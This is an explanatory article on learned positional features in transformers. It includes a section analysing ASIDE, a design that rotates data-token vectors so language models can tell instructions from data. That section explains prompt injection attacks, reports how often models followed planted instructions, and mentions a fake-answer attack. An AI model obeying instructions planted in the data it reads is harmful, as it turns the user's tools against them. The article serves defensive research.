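Clearly visible structure in a position feature may make little difference to prediction. A 2026 experiment replaced RoPE's fixed step of one position per token with a learned step. The transformers had about 6.4 million parameters and processed English and Chinese Wikipedia one byte at a time. A small network computed each byte's step, and the byte's position was the running total of these steps. Every step started at about 1, so the model began with ordinary RoPE.

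After training, the average step was 0.79 for lowercase letters, 1.10 for capitals, 1.18 for punctuation that ends a sentence and 2.12 for a new line. The network had placed letters within a word closer together and lines farther apart. A second version learned separate steps for each layer. In most layers after the first, the space in a name such as "New York" got a smaller step than the space in "York New", although the network computed the step before processing the second word.

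Yet training loss was almost the same as with ordinary RoPE. The experimenter argued that the steps must help somewhat, because otherwise training would not have shaped them. That is plausible, but a small advantage early in training could be enough to shape them, and the finished network might get the same information about boundaries from the bytes themselves.

The loss comparison uses separately trained networks, so it also can't show how much a trained network relies on its learned steps. Setting every step to the network's average would test this within the same trained network. Shuffling the steps among the bytes would test whether their alignment with word boundaries matters.

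### ASIDE: marking instructions and data

The difference between in-place and retrained tests matters in practice for ASIDE, a design meant to make language models safer. Software often gives a model both instructions and data, such as a request to summarise some emails and the emails themselves. In a prompt injection attack, the data also contains an instruction, which the model may follow. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token a role, either instruction or data, and rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees before the first layer. This role is the structural coordinate. Unlike RoPE, the rotation changes the token vector itself, so it also affects the values and the residual stream.

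The ASIDE paper compares six models fine-tuned with ASIDE to standard versions fine-tuned on the same data, which used special markers and a written explanation to separate the roles. None of the training targeted safety. On four benchmarks of attacks hidden in data, the average success rate fell from 14.7 per cent in the standard versions to 4.9 per cent with ASIDE, from 15.3 to 8.8, from 45.6 to 28.1, and from 45 to 36. Some individual models did worse with ASIDE on particular benchmarks.

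To explain the improvement, Zverev and colleagues examined the models' internal vectors. In ASIDE, a probe distinguished instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the start, while in the standard model this took several layers. The probe was also perfect at the start in ISE, an earlier design that adds a learned vector for each role, but ISE gave almost no protection on average. In ISE's later layers, the probe's accuracy fell to about the standard model's level.

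In their second analysis, Zverev and colleagues trained a classifier on each model to find a direction in its internal vectors that is active when a token belongs to an instruction. In the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, this direction was wrongly active on 12 per cent of data tokens and 39 per cent of tokens in planted instructions. In ASIDE, the figures were 5 and 15 per cent. This fits the intended mechanism, but the non-instruction examples used to train ASIDE's classifier had the data rotation, so the classifier may partly have learned to detect the rotation.

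The ASIDE paper also compares ASIDE's vectors with the standard model's, layer by layer, to see whether fine-tuning had taught the network to undo the rotation. The average cosine similarity rose from near 0 to 0.8 at layer 8, then fell to about 0.7. For ISE, it exceeded 0.9. The rotation apparently has a lasting effect, but this comparison does not show what either model uses the difference for.

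The most direct evidence comes from a test by Zverev and colleagues, who took 1,000 examples with an instruction planted in the data and removed the rotation from the planted tokens only, falsely marking them as instructions. With the same weights and text, the model followed the planted instruction almost twice as often, a change in the predicted direction. Neither a probe nor a comparison with the standard model could show that the false marking changed the model's behaviour.

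Another possible explanation is that the model may understand the planted text better without the rotation, because it saw unrotated vectors throughout pretraining. Asking the model questions about that text in both conditions would help to settle this. The reverse edit, rotating the user's real instruction, would also help. It should make the model less likely to follow the instruction but still able to say what it was.

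Zverev and colleagues also compared eight rotation angles in Qwen3 8B and found that training with a 90-degree rotation best separated instructions from data, with a score of 71.4 per cent. They trained a new model for each angle, so the comparison does not show how a model trained at 90 degrees would respond to data rotated by 45. Changing the angle in the trained model would test that and show whether obedience falls gradually as the rotation increases.

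For a safety feature, it matters whether the network uses the coordinate as intended. The software assigns the roles, so an attacker who writes an email cannot give it the role of an instruction, but this protects the user only to the extent that the network relies on the role. A network that relied on wording or layout instead could still do well on ordinary tests, but an attacker can imitate wording and layout. One attack in the benchmarks does this with a fake answer followed by what looks like a new instruction.

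### What each combination of results supports

In this table, "named heads" are those the experimenter chose before the final test, and "random heads" are sets of equal size.

| Attention, on against off | True against false coordinates | Copying patterns | Behaviour | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in the named heads | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | These patterns do not depend on the feature for these texts |
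| Changes | Same effect on attention | Not tested | Not tested | The network reacts to the channel, with no sign that true structure matters |
| Changes | Different effects on attention | Not tested | Not tested | Attention depends on the coordinate's content |
| Changes | Different effects on attention | All heads recover everything (RoPE) | Not tested | No more than in the row above |
| Changes | Different effects on attention | Named heads recover no more than random heads | Not tested | Attention depends on the content, but the predicted heads have no special role in the output |
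| Changes | Different effects on attention | Named heads recover more than random heads, and patterns from false coordinates recover less | Not tested | The content affects the output partly through these heads |
| Changes | Different effects on attention | As in the row above | Answers become random under a false coordinate | The network depends on the feature, but damage could explain the errors |
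| Changes | Different effects on attention | As in the row above | Answers follow the false coordinate | The network uses the coordinate for this task, and these heads carry part of its effect on the output |
| No change in any head | Different effects on the output | Nothing to copy | Answers follow the false coordinate | The network uses the coordinate without changing attention weights, which is impossible if the feature acts only on scores |
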